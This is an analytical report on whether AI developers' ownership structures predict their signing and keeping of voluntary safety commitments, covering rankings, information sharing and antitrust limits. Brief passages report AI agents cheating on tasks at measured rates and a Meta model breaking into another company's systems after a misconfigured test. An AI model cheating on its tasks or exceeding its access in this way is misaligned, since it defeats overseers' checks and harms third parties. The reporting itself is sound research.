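The accord is decent evidence that a controlling founder can act fast. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) traces it to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg discussed some principles with Huang and sent a draft round, and Huang helped to win over the other guests before they met Trump for lunch on 29 September. The process took about a week. Zuckerberg could offer Meta's signature knowing that no other shareholder could overrule him.

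But Pichai and Huang signed on the same day. Pichai is a hired manager, and Huang has less than 4% of Nvidia's votes. A chief executive doesn't need control of the company to sign one page with no penalties and, at that point, no dates. Control should matter more when a promise requires more of the company than this one did.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Their reasons are unclear. Ownership is one possible reason, because a manager who answers to scattered shareholders might want to consult the board and the lawyers first. But Nvidia's ownership is just as scattered, and Huang signed and recruited others.

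The reasons may have had little to do with ownership. Bezos no longer runs Amazon from day to day, so he may not have been the right person to commit the company. Microsoft and Amazon earn substantial revenue from hosting other companies' models, and they may have thought that a document about training frontier models was mainly for OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone may also have disliked the draft. Because only eight companies were involved and there was only one week of preparation, who signed is weak evidence about the effects of ownership.

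### Making it harder to leave

Zuckerberg's votes let him either keep a costly promise or drop it, as is true of Anthropic's founders. For a competitor deciding whether to rely on Meta, a change of mind by Zuckerberg looks like a bigger danger than impatient shareholders, at least for promises that carry no penalty and that nobody outside the company can enforce. Shareholders of a fast-growing AI company probably would object to a long and expensive delay, so protection from them is worth something. But the xAI record suggests that a founder's priorities can change within months, and Meta's competitors have no way to hold Zuckerberg to the accord.

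A founder who wanted to be believed could give up some of this freedom. Meta could amend its charter to require two-thirds of the votes to remove a member of the safety committee or to repeal the rule itself. Zuckerberg could propose this through the board and pass it alone with his 61%. To undo it, he would then need another 5.7 percentage points, or about 15% of the votes that other people hold. The rule would have to cover removal from the committee as well as from the board, since otherwise the other directors could take a member off the committee while leaving them on the board.

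The same two-thirds threshold would have different effects at other companies. Page and Brin, who hold 52% of the votes at Alphabet, would need about 31% of the votes held by others to reach it. Musk's 79% already exceeds it, so the rule would not restrain him, and SpaceX would need a separate vote of its other shareholders.

Meta already has a committee with this kind of protection because a regulator required it. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, settled a privacy case against the company, then called Facebook, for $5 billion. The settlement required an independent privacy committee of the board. An independent nominating committee chooses its members, and only a supermajority can remove them. The FTC said it wanted to end Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over decisions affecting users' privacy.

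The privacy committee has not solved Meta's privacy problems. In 2023 the FTC said an outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme. It also accused Meta of violating the settlement, and Meta disputed the accusation. Still, the assessor's findings reached the FTC, which could take the company to court. Under the accord, the safety auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the company apparently does not have to show them to anyone else.

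## Who signed which safety commitments, and who kept them

Between July 2023 and November 2026, AI companies signed five main sets of joint safety commitments. If a charity, a trust or a controlling founder makes a company more cooperative, companies with one should be more likely to have signed these commitments and to have kept them. Whether they kept them is the more useful evidence.

### Five commitments

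The commitments make quite different demands:

- Companies that signed the White House commitments of July 2023 promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about the risks.
- Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promised to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them.
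- The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents to regulators.
- The White House accord of September 2026 calls for internal controls, audits and a committee of the board.
- The Paris Call of November 2026 calls for ways to shut models down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents.

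| Company | Who controls it | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code 2025 | White House accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Charity | Yes | Yes | All | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Trust and founders | Yes | Yes | All | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Founders | Yes | Yes | All | Yes | No |
| Meta | Founder | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | No |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Founder | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
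| DeepSeek | Founder | No | No | None | No | No |
| Microsoft | No controlling owner | Yes | Yes | All | No | Yes |
| Amazon | No controlling owner | Yes | Yes | All | No | No |
| Nvidia | No controlling owner | Yes | Yes | Not on the 2025 list | Yes | No |
| Alibaba | No controlling owner | No | No | None | No | No |
| Z.ai | No controlling owner | No | Yes | None | No | No |
| Mistral | Private shareholders | No | Yes | All | No | Yes |

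Nvidia signed the 2023 commitments in a second round that September and joined the Seoul commitments after the summit. Most of the entries for the EU code match the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine developers. The list of Paris Call signatories comes from a Canadian government statement, which Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, summarized in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*.

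Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed all five. Seven American companies in the table could in principle have done so, excluding xAI, which had launched just days before the first commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic are also the only two of the seven with a charity or a trust over the board. The probability of picking that pair at random is one in 21. But the same probability applies to anything else that only these two have in common, such as their dependence on selling AI models.

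Founder control is a poor predictor of whether a company signs. Google, xAI and Meta are all under founder control, but each responded differently to the EU code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Google signed all three chapters. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained that other parts, especially on copyright, would harm innovation. Meta refused the whole code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the law it was meant to explain.

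Meta probably refused to sign the code more because of European regulation than because of safety checks. Signing is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which binds Meta whether it signs or not. Fourteen months after the refusal, Zuckerberg drafted an accord that calls for audits and board oversight. He seems to have been more comfortable with a page of voluntary American promises than with a detailed code tied to a law that carries fines.

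OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and six smaller companies signed the Paris Call, as did the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The text, published in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), states that no country, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. It sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak.

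The complaint applies to most of the five. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from American rules on sentencing software to the EU's AI Act, and considers the voluntary commitments of frontier companies the weakest in design. As with the White House accord, signing requires so little of a company that it is weak evidence of willingness to cooperate when more is required.

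### Keeping the Seoul promise

The Seoul commitments are the easiest to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found frameworks from twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It names six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, which is now called Z.ai. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026.

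Country is a better guide than ownership to which signatories kept this promise. All three Chinese signatories failed to publish. Inflection was the only American company among the six that did not publish, and it had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit. The other American signatories all published, whether they had a charity, a trust, a controlling founder or scattered shareholders. Of the two signatories with close ties to the government of Abu Dhabi, G42 published and the Technology Innovation Institute did not.

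Keeping the promise also takes more than publishing a framework. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Its Grok 4 model exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability, and xAI published its final framework late and without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually describes a model's test results, although it had committed to share such results.

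Frameworks published since January 2026 are weaker evidence of goodwill, because California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of these companies surely guard their weights without disclosing how, and any study based on public disclosures would miss this.

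It is too early to judge anybody on the White House accord, because its first deadlines have yet to pass.

### Two sets of grades

Stelling and colleagues also measured how much each framework commits its company to do. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject and 100% if it covered the subject in an exemplary way. Phrases such as "may consider" scored lower than firm promises.

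Many of the criteria are standard practice in aviation and nuclear power, so low scores were to be expected. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

The governance criteria include who makes decisions, who audits them and what the board oversees. Most companies scored poorly on them. Only Anthropic describes in any detail an executive who does the job of a risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

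The AI Safety Index covers safety frameworks and five other areas: risk assessment, current harms, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators across these areas, using evidence gathered up to June 2026. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator counted. The overall score is the average across the six areas, on a scale where an A is 4.0.

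| Company | Framework score | Governance part | Average of the other three parts | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 29% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 23% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 23% | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 16% | F (0.65) |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 16% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 17% | Not graded |
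| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 13% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | No framework | | | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | No framework | | | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | No framework | | | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No framework | | | F (0.33) |

The remaining companies in the framework study were G42 (24%), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%).

The two companies with a charity or a trust over the board lead both rankings. In the framework study, they are at least 12 points ahead of every other company in the table. Ownership explains little of the variation among the other companies. Index scores for founder-controlled companies range from 0.47 for DeepSeek to 2.01 for Google DeepMind, a wider gap than the one between Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

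Google DeepMind is the clearest exception to the pattern. It has no charity or trust over it, but it is only 0.27 behind OpenAI in the Index. It does worse in the framework study, where it is a point behind Meta, because its framework relies heavily on discretionary wording. G42 is another exception, since it has no charity or trust over it and came third in that study. However, the study's researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped G42 write its framework.

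Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists the leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Google DeepMind and Meta, among the companies that have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

On governance, the three American companies with no controlling owner scored between 21% and 25%, and the three controlled by founders scored between 12% and 16%. With only three companies in each group, the difference could easily be chance, but it is consistent with founders who can outvote everybody seeing little need for officers and auditors who might contradict them. The Index's reviewers also found that xAI's framework names no clear decision-maker or oversight body, that Meta's gives the board no power over releases, and that nobody outside Google can tell which internal body could stop a release against the executives' wishes.

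### Credit for structure and disclosure

Part of Anthropic's and OpenAI's lead comes from how the graders define safety. One of the Index's indicators is whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety above profit. A company with an unusual structure can therefore earn a better grade for that structure, whether or not it improves the company's behavior.

The graders also got much more information about some structures than others. Their evidence sheet has a long entry on Anthropic's trust and an even longer one on OpenAI's charity. The whole entry for Meta is "For-profit company", with no mention of Zuckerberg's votes. The Future of Life Institute told graders in the previous edition that Anthropic's structure was "Finetuned for the ability to handle extreme events with humanity's interests in mind". The 2026 edition omits this sentence, which is an improvement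 because it is disputed whether the structure would work in such an event.

Leaving out the governance and information-sharing grades seems to have little effect on the ranking. Converting the published letter grades to numbers puts Anthropic about 0.6 points ahead of Google DeepMind. This lead falls to just under 0.5 without the governance grade, and to about 0.4 without the information-sharing grade as well. The top four companies stay in the same order. In the framework study, leaving out governance puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, but both remain well ahead of the rest.

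Credit for disclosure is harder to remove, because it affects nearly every grade. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had substantially implemented their frameworks, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind are still in the process. Meta may just be describing itself more generously than OpenAI does, so this doesn't show that Meta is ahead.

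The Index also gives credit for signing the Seoul commitments and the EU code, so it can't serve as independent evidence that signatories behave better. It gives credit for answering the institute's own survey too. The five companies that answered in 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) are the top five in the ranking. xAI, which had answered before, didn't answer this time and fell from fourth place to seventh. Careful companies may be more willing to answer surveys, but answering also gives a company a chance to supply evidence in its favor.

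Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compiles such tests. One measure is how often AI agents cheat on the tasks they are given. The *Tracker* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. This ranking is close to the Index's, with the same top two companies.

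But another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of runs. The gap between Google's two models is larger than the gap between its better one and Grok, even though the two Google models have the same owners, so differences between individual models can easily outweigh any effect of ownership. The tracker also isn't entirely independent of the companies, because Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, co-founded Gray Swan.

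### Other explanations for the ranking

Whether a developer releases its models' weights could explain much of what ownership seems to explain. A developer that releases weights can't monitor how people use the model, repair its safeguards or withdraw it, and so may find many safety standards impractical. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and Nvidia signed a joint letter on open weights while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which hold the top three places in the Index, did not sign. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also did worst in Gray Swan's tests.

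Unlike the ownership explanation, this explanation fits Google, but it fails to predict who signs commitments. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, signed both the letter and the Paris Call, even though nobody can shut down a model that other people have already downloaded. Meta's framework also scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's.

Company size explains the low scores in the framework ranking better than the high ones. Cohere came last and Magic third from last, and both are small companies that probably have few people to spare for writing policies. At the top end, Anthropic scored nearly twice as high as Microsoft or Amazon, despite having far less revenue in 2025.

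A company that depends on selling AI models might care more about its reputation for safety than one that depends on advertising or cloud computing. OpenAI and Anthropic fit this theory. Cohere and Mistral don't, since they also make their money from models but came last in the framework study and the Index, respectively. Among large developers, the effect of a company's revenue source can't be separated from the effect of its ownership.

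Country explains most of the gaps in the table of commitments. Chinese companies could hardly sign a White House document, and their own government regulates them differently. They must register their models and pass security assessments before launch, and regulators treat many nominally voluntary standards as requirements in practice. The Future of Life Institute cautions that this may partly explain why they make so few voluntary promises. It is only a partial excuse, though, because the institute found no binding national rules in China that explicitly address the most extreme risks. On current harms, the area of the Index that depends most on testing models, Z.ai and Alibaba got a C-, ahead of Meta's D- and xAI's F. Country doesn't explain why American companies' grades range from a C+ to an F, or why a French company came last although Europe has some of the strictest AI law.

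Companies' political alignment with the administration is a poor predictor of which commitments they signed. Anthropic signed the White House accord, although it refused to loosen its limits on military use of its models and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google all signed agreements to supply the military, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Yet OpenAI and Microsoft also signed the Paris Call, which the American government did not join. Politics could still be the reason that Google, Meta and xAI did not sign the Paris Call, but none of them seems to have explained its absence.

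Leaders' views are probably the strongest alternative to ownership as an explanation for how companies act on safety. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the latest Index, and the reviewers noticed that it took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a leadership reshuffle. Zuckerberg controlled Meta before and after the reshuffle, and Musk controlled xAI throughout its fall from fourth to seventh. Unchanged ownership can't explain these changes, although it can explain why nobody else could prevent them.

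Leaders' beliefs could also explain which companies rank highest. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all worried about advanced AI from the start. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for an independent legal structure, and Google turned them down in 2021. DeepMind's ownership therefore differs from that of the other two, yet it ranks just behind them in the Index, which suggests that beliefs matter more than ownership structure.

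However, a chief executive's concern about AI risk does not ensure that the company acts on it. Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive and supported a California safety bill in 2024, yet his AI company got an F. Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Z.ai, is the only head of a company in the Index who signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, but Z.ai has still not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

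## Sharing safety information between rival companies

Companies get some credit for signing public commitments but usually none for quietly warning a competitor about a dangerous flaw. American AI developers still exchange some safety information through an industry body, the government, and tests of each other's models. Companies of every ownership type take part, so ownership may affect how much a company tells its rivals more than whether it tells them anything.

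### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum had the same six members in June 2026, according to its director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026).

In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Their experts and lawyers had spent the previous year defining its scope, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers:

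- flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as ways around its safeguards (called jailbreaks)
- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for the information a company receives, all related to safety or security. If Google describes a new jailbreak to OpenAI, for example, OpenAI may use the details to strengthen its safeguards and train its models to resist the attack, but not to build a better product.

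Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged information about vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to its *Progress Update* of February 2026. They have also prepared guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" but has not published how many warnings members sent, how quickly, or who sent them. A comment on *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

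*Frontier Model Forum*, a business-risk article citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing ways to detect Chinese developers copying their models by training on the models' answers. This sharing has a commercial purpose as well as a protective one, so even a company that cared only about profit would gladly take part. It is therefore little evidence of whether companies would share information when doing so would hurt their business.

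Of the Forum's six members, one is under a charity, one has a trust, two are controlled by their founders and two have no controlling owner. Nvidia and Musk's xAI are not members, although both signed the White House accord. The Forum said in February that it wanted to try sharing information with frontier companies that are not members.

Faster sharing might help AI companies avoid repeating each other's mistakes. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that in the summer of 2026 a contractor called Irregular misconfigured a security test, which gave a Meta model internet access. The model then broke into another company's systems. Irregular said the misconfiguration was the same type that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. It isn't clear whether a warning from Anthropic could have reached Meta in time, but developers can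 easily learn from each other's mistakes of this kind.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) notes that all the models were already publicly available. Each company also relaxed some of its models' safeguards to keep those safeguards from interfering with the tests.

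Neither company's models did better on every test. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of whether models make up facts, so they gave fewer false answers but also fewer useful ones. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

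Publishing a finding that a competitor's model is safer takes some willingness to be embarrassed. The exercise required little commercial sacrifice, though, because neither company had to reveal how it had trained its models, and the models were already on sale. That also meant the tests came too late to stop an unsafe release. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but it would also show a competitor what a company planned to release.

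The testing exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic fits the theory that companies cooperate more when a charity or trust has power over the board. But the two companies could just as well have cooperated because their founders had worked together at OpenAI and their safety researchers already studied similar problems. There is no sign that OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's trustees proposed the tests.

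### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, the same two companies jointly announced a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had promptly reported their findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

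*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confusing week before the joint statement. On the Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the newer standards, but outside cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On the Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster switch to those standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, supported the call. Bitcoin fell sharply, shares in security companies soared, and even experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. The joint statement was partly an attempt to clear up the confusion.

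OpenAI and Anthropic had good reasons to cooperate here that were unrelated to their charters. Both had made similar discoveries, so neither would lose an exclusive advantage by announcing its own. Both also depend on the vulnerable cryptography and plan to move their systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. A company that had found the weaknesses alone would have faced a harder decision, because announcing them would have revealed an ability that its competitors might not have known was possible.

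It is not public whether the companies showed each other their methods. They may have communicated mainly through the government. But they jointly announced that they would strengthen safeguards against using their models to develop attacks on widely used cryptography, a small shared limit on their products.

### What competition law allows

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Breaking it can be a crime, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. A court considering an exchange between AI companies would roughly proceed as follows:

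1. It asks whether separate companies reached an agreement. A company that delays its own model by its own decision has not.
2. It asks whether the agreement fixes prices, limits output or divides up customers. Courts normally condemn such agreements without hearing excuses.
3. If the agreement does none of these things, the court weighs its harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Lawyers call this the rule of reason, and it covers most exchanges of information.

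An exchange of information can also be evidence of a secret agreement. If two companies tell each other their release dates and then both postpone their models, a court may infer that they agreed to the delay.

| What the companies exchange | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak, or technical signs of an attack | Low, because it helps a rival repair its product and reveals little about business plans |
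| Safety results for models already on sale | Low |
| Methods of testing for dangerous capabilities | Fairly low, if each company remains free to do more |
| The abilities of an unreleased model | Higher, because they reveal what a rival will soon sell |
| Release dates, prices or plans for computing power | High |
| A promise to delay or limit development | Highest, because the companies would be agreeing to compete less |

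The Forum's agreement mostly covers information from the top of the table. Information about dangerous capabilities is difficult to share because a warning that an unreleased model is unusually good at hacking may also reveal to competitors that it is unusually good at programming. This helps to explain why the agreement restricts how they can use the information.

A sincere concern for safety is not a legal defence for an agreement to compete less. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court said that Congress had chosen competition, and that a defendant cannot justify restricting it by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow development because racing is dangerous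 would be relying on a very similar argument.

AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a September complaint in which customers allege that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. A complaint is not evidence that an agreement exists, but even a weak case takes time and money to defend and gives lawyers a reason to discourage further meetings between the companies.

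### The guidance that went missing

From 2000 to 2024, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the FTC had guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These explained how the agencies judged information sharing and included "safety zones" for collaborations they would normally not challenge. The general safety zone covered competitors with a combined market share of no more than 20%.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to American Action Forum, a think tank, they objected that the guidelines relied on outdated analysis and on policy statements the agencies had already withdrawn. The FTC voted three to two to withdraw them, with Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voting against.

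The withdrawal did not make any exchange illegal, because the guidelines only described how the agencies would enforce the law. The 20% safety zone would not have covered the Forum's members anyway, since their combined share of the market for frontier models is surely far above 20%. But the companies did lose a public explanation that their lawyers could cite when approving a meeting.

In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. That guidance survives, and Pillsbury, a law firm, still cites it. In 2015 Congress created a specific antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, but it lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress extended it temporarily. Neither the guidance nor the exemption clearly covers a discovery that a model deceives its testers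 or could help someone make a biological weapon.

In February 2026 the DOJ and FTC asked the public what new guidelines should cover, including on information and data sharing. In their request, the agencies acknowledged that withdrawing the earlier guidelines had "left the industry without guidance in this important area" (DOJ and FTC, 2026). They do not appear to have issued a replacement. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, opposed a special exemption for AI safety but thought that some guidance would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the DOJ tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Customers could still sue over a plan that the DOJ did not intend to challenge.

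AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC Chair Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. A narrower bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would protect only the sharing of threat information (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*).

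The critics' suspicion is reasonable for agreements to slow AI development, which could raise prices and protect the leading companies, but it is much less convincing for sharing information about jailbreaks. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, competitors that notify the antitrust agencies of a joint research venture are liable only for actual losses, not triple damages, if they later lose a lawsuit over it.

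### Charities, benefit corporations and the accord

A company with a nonprofit parent is still subject to the Sherman Act. The engineers' society was itself a nonprofit, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly applied the act to the National Collegiate Athletic Association, the nonprofit that runs American college sports. The FTC has limited authority over true charities, but OpenAI's business is a for-profit company. Even if the FTC could not act, the DOJ, state attorneys general and customers could sue.

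Public-benefit status does not exempt a company from federal competition law either, because state company law can't authorize directors to break federal law. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' profits on safety questions, and this duty might help persuade a judge that an exchange of safety information had an honest purpose. But judges give more weight to an agreement's effect on competition than to the companies' reasons for making it.

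The White House accord does not exempt the companies' regular meetings from antitrust law either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, although they argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their programme. Only Congress can authorize an exemption. It did so in the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors under certain conditions, including the attorney general's approval. The accord does not seem to use this procedure. The administration has asked six companies to meet and set standards, but it opposes the broad legal protection that some of them want.

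The same problem affects a standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and that the model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The companies first wanted federal oversight but now intend to go ahead without it, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch the body by early 2027. FINRA's legal protection depends largely on supervision by a federal agency, which approves its rules. A private body without that supervision could still publish and recommend tests, but it would have much weaker legal protection if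 it punished a company for releasing a model too soon.

### When one rival owns part of another

Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and sell its models, so they have some reason to protect it and several ways to contact it. If either company notices an attack on Claude, it can alert Anthropic's engineers without going through the Forum.

Owning a stake in a rival gives a company only a weak financial reason to share safety information. Suppose Google discovers a flaw that would cost Anthropic $1 billion in profit if criminals exploited it. With a stake of about 13%, Google would bear around $130 million of that loss. If the failure would also increase Google's profit from Gemini by more than $130 million, Google would make more money by keeping quiet. It might still warn Anthropic because a scandal would hurt the whole industry, or because its engineers think it is right.

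Competition authorities also scrutinize shareholdings. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had acquired rights to share in revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. They warned that the partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that other developers could not get. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

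Sharing safety information with a rival can also give it commercially useful information. If Anthropic explains to Amazon how an attacker stole some data, it may also have to explain how it stores its models and which customers were using them. A company could reduce this risk by sending security reports to a separate team that has no role in developing or pricing competing models.

Under regulatory scrutiny of their partnership, Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, which closed one channel for sharing information. In November 2024 the US Department of Justice asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but it dropped the request four months later. Partial ownership is therefore an awkward basis for cooperation. Under the Sherman Act, a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary normally count as one company, so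 Google can share any information with its DeepMind unit, but a 13% stake in Anthropic does not make Google and Anthropic one company.

### Telling investors and telling rivals

Since listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic has had to describe its main risks in regular public reports. It must also normally disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors. These disclosures can inform competitors as well as shareholders, although a company has good reason to leave out technical details that would help an attacker.

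Investors can also sue over what a company leaves out, even when its founders have enough votes to protect the directors from removal, as Page and Brin did at Alphabet. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed data from its social network, Google+. Its legal staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators, and Google kept quiet for months. Shareholders sued after the press revealed the flaw. An appeals court cited the memo when it let their case proceed, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million.

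Lawyers may unfortunately conclude that their clients should write less down. A written account of a near miss helps engineers at other companies, but a plaintiff can use it to show that managers knew about the danger. Sending it to the Forum's five other members creates more copies and may forfeit the confidentiality that normally protects a lawyer's advice. The Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear lawsuits, penalties or competitive disadvantage. It wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting to regulators, so that a company doesn't trigger a legal duty by asking its competitors for help.

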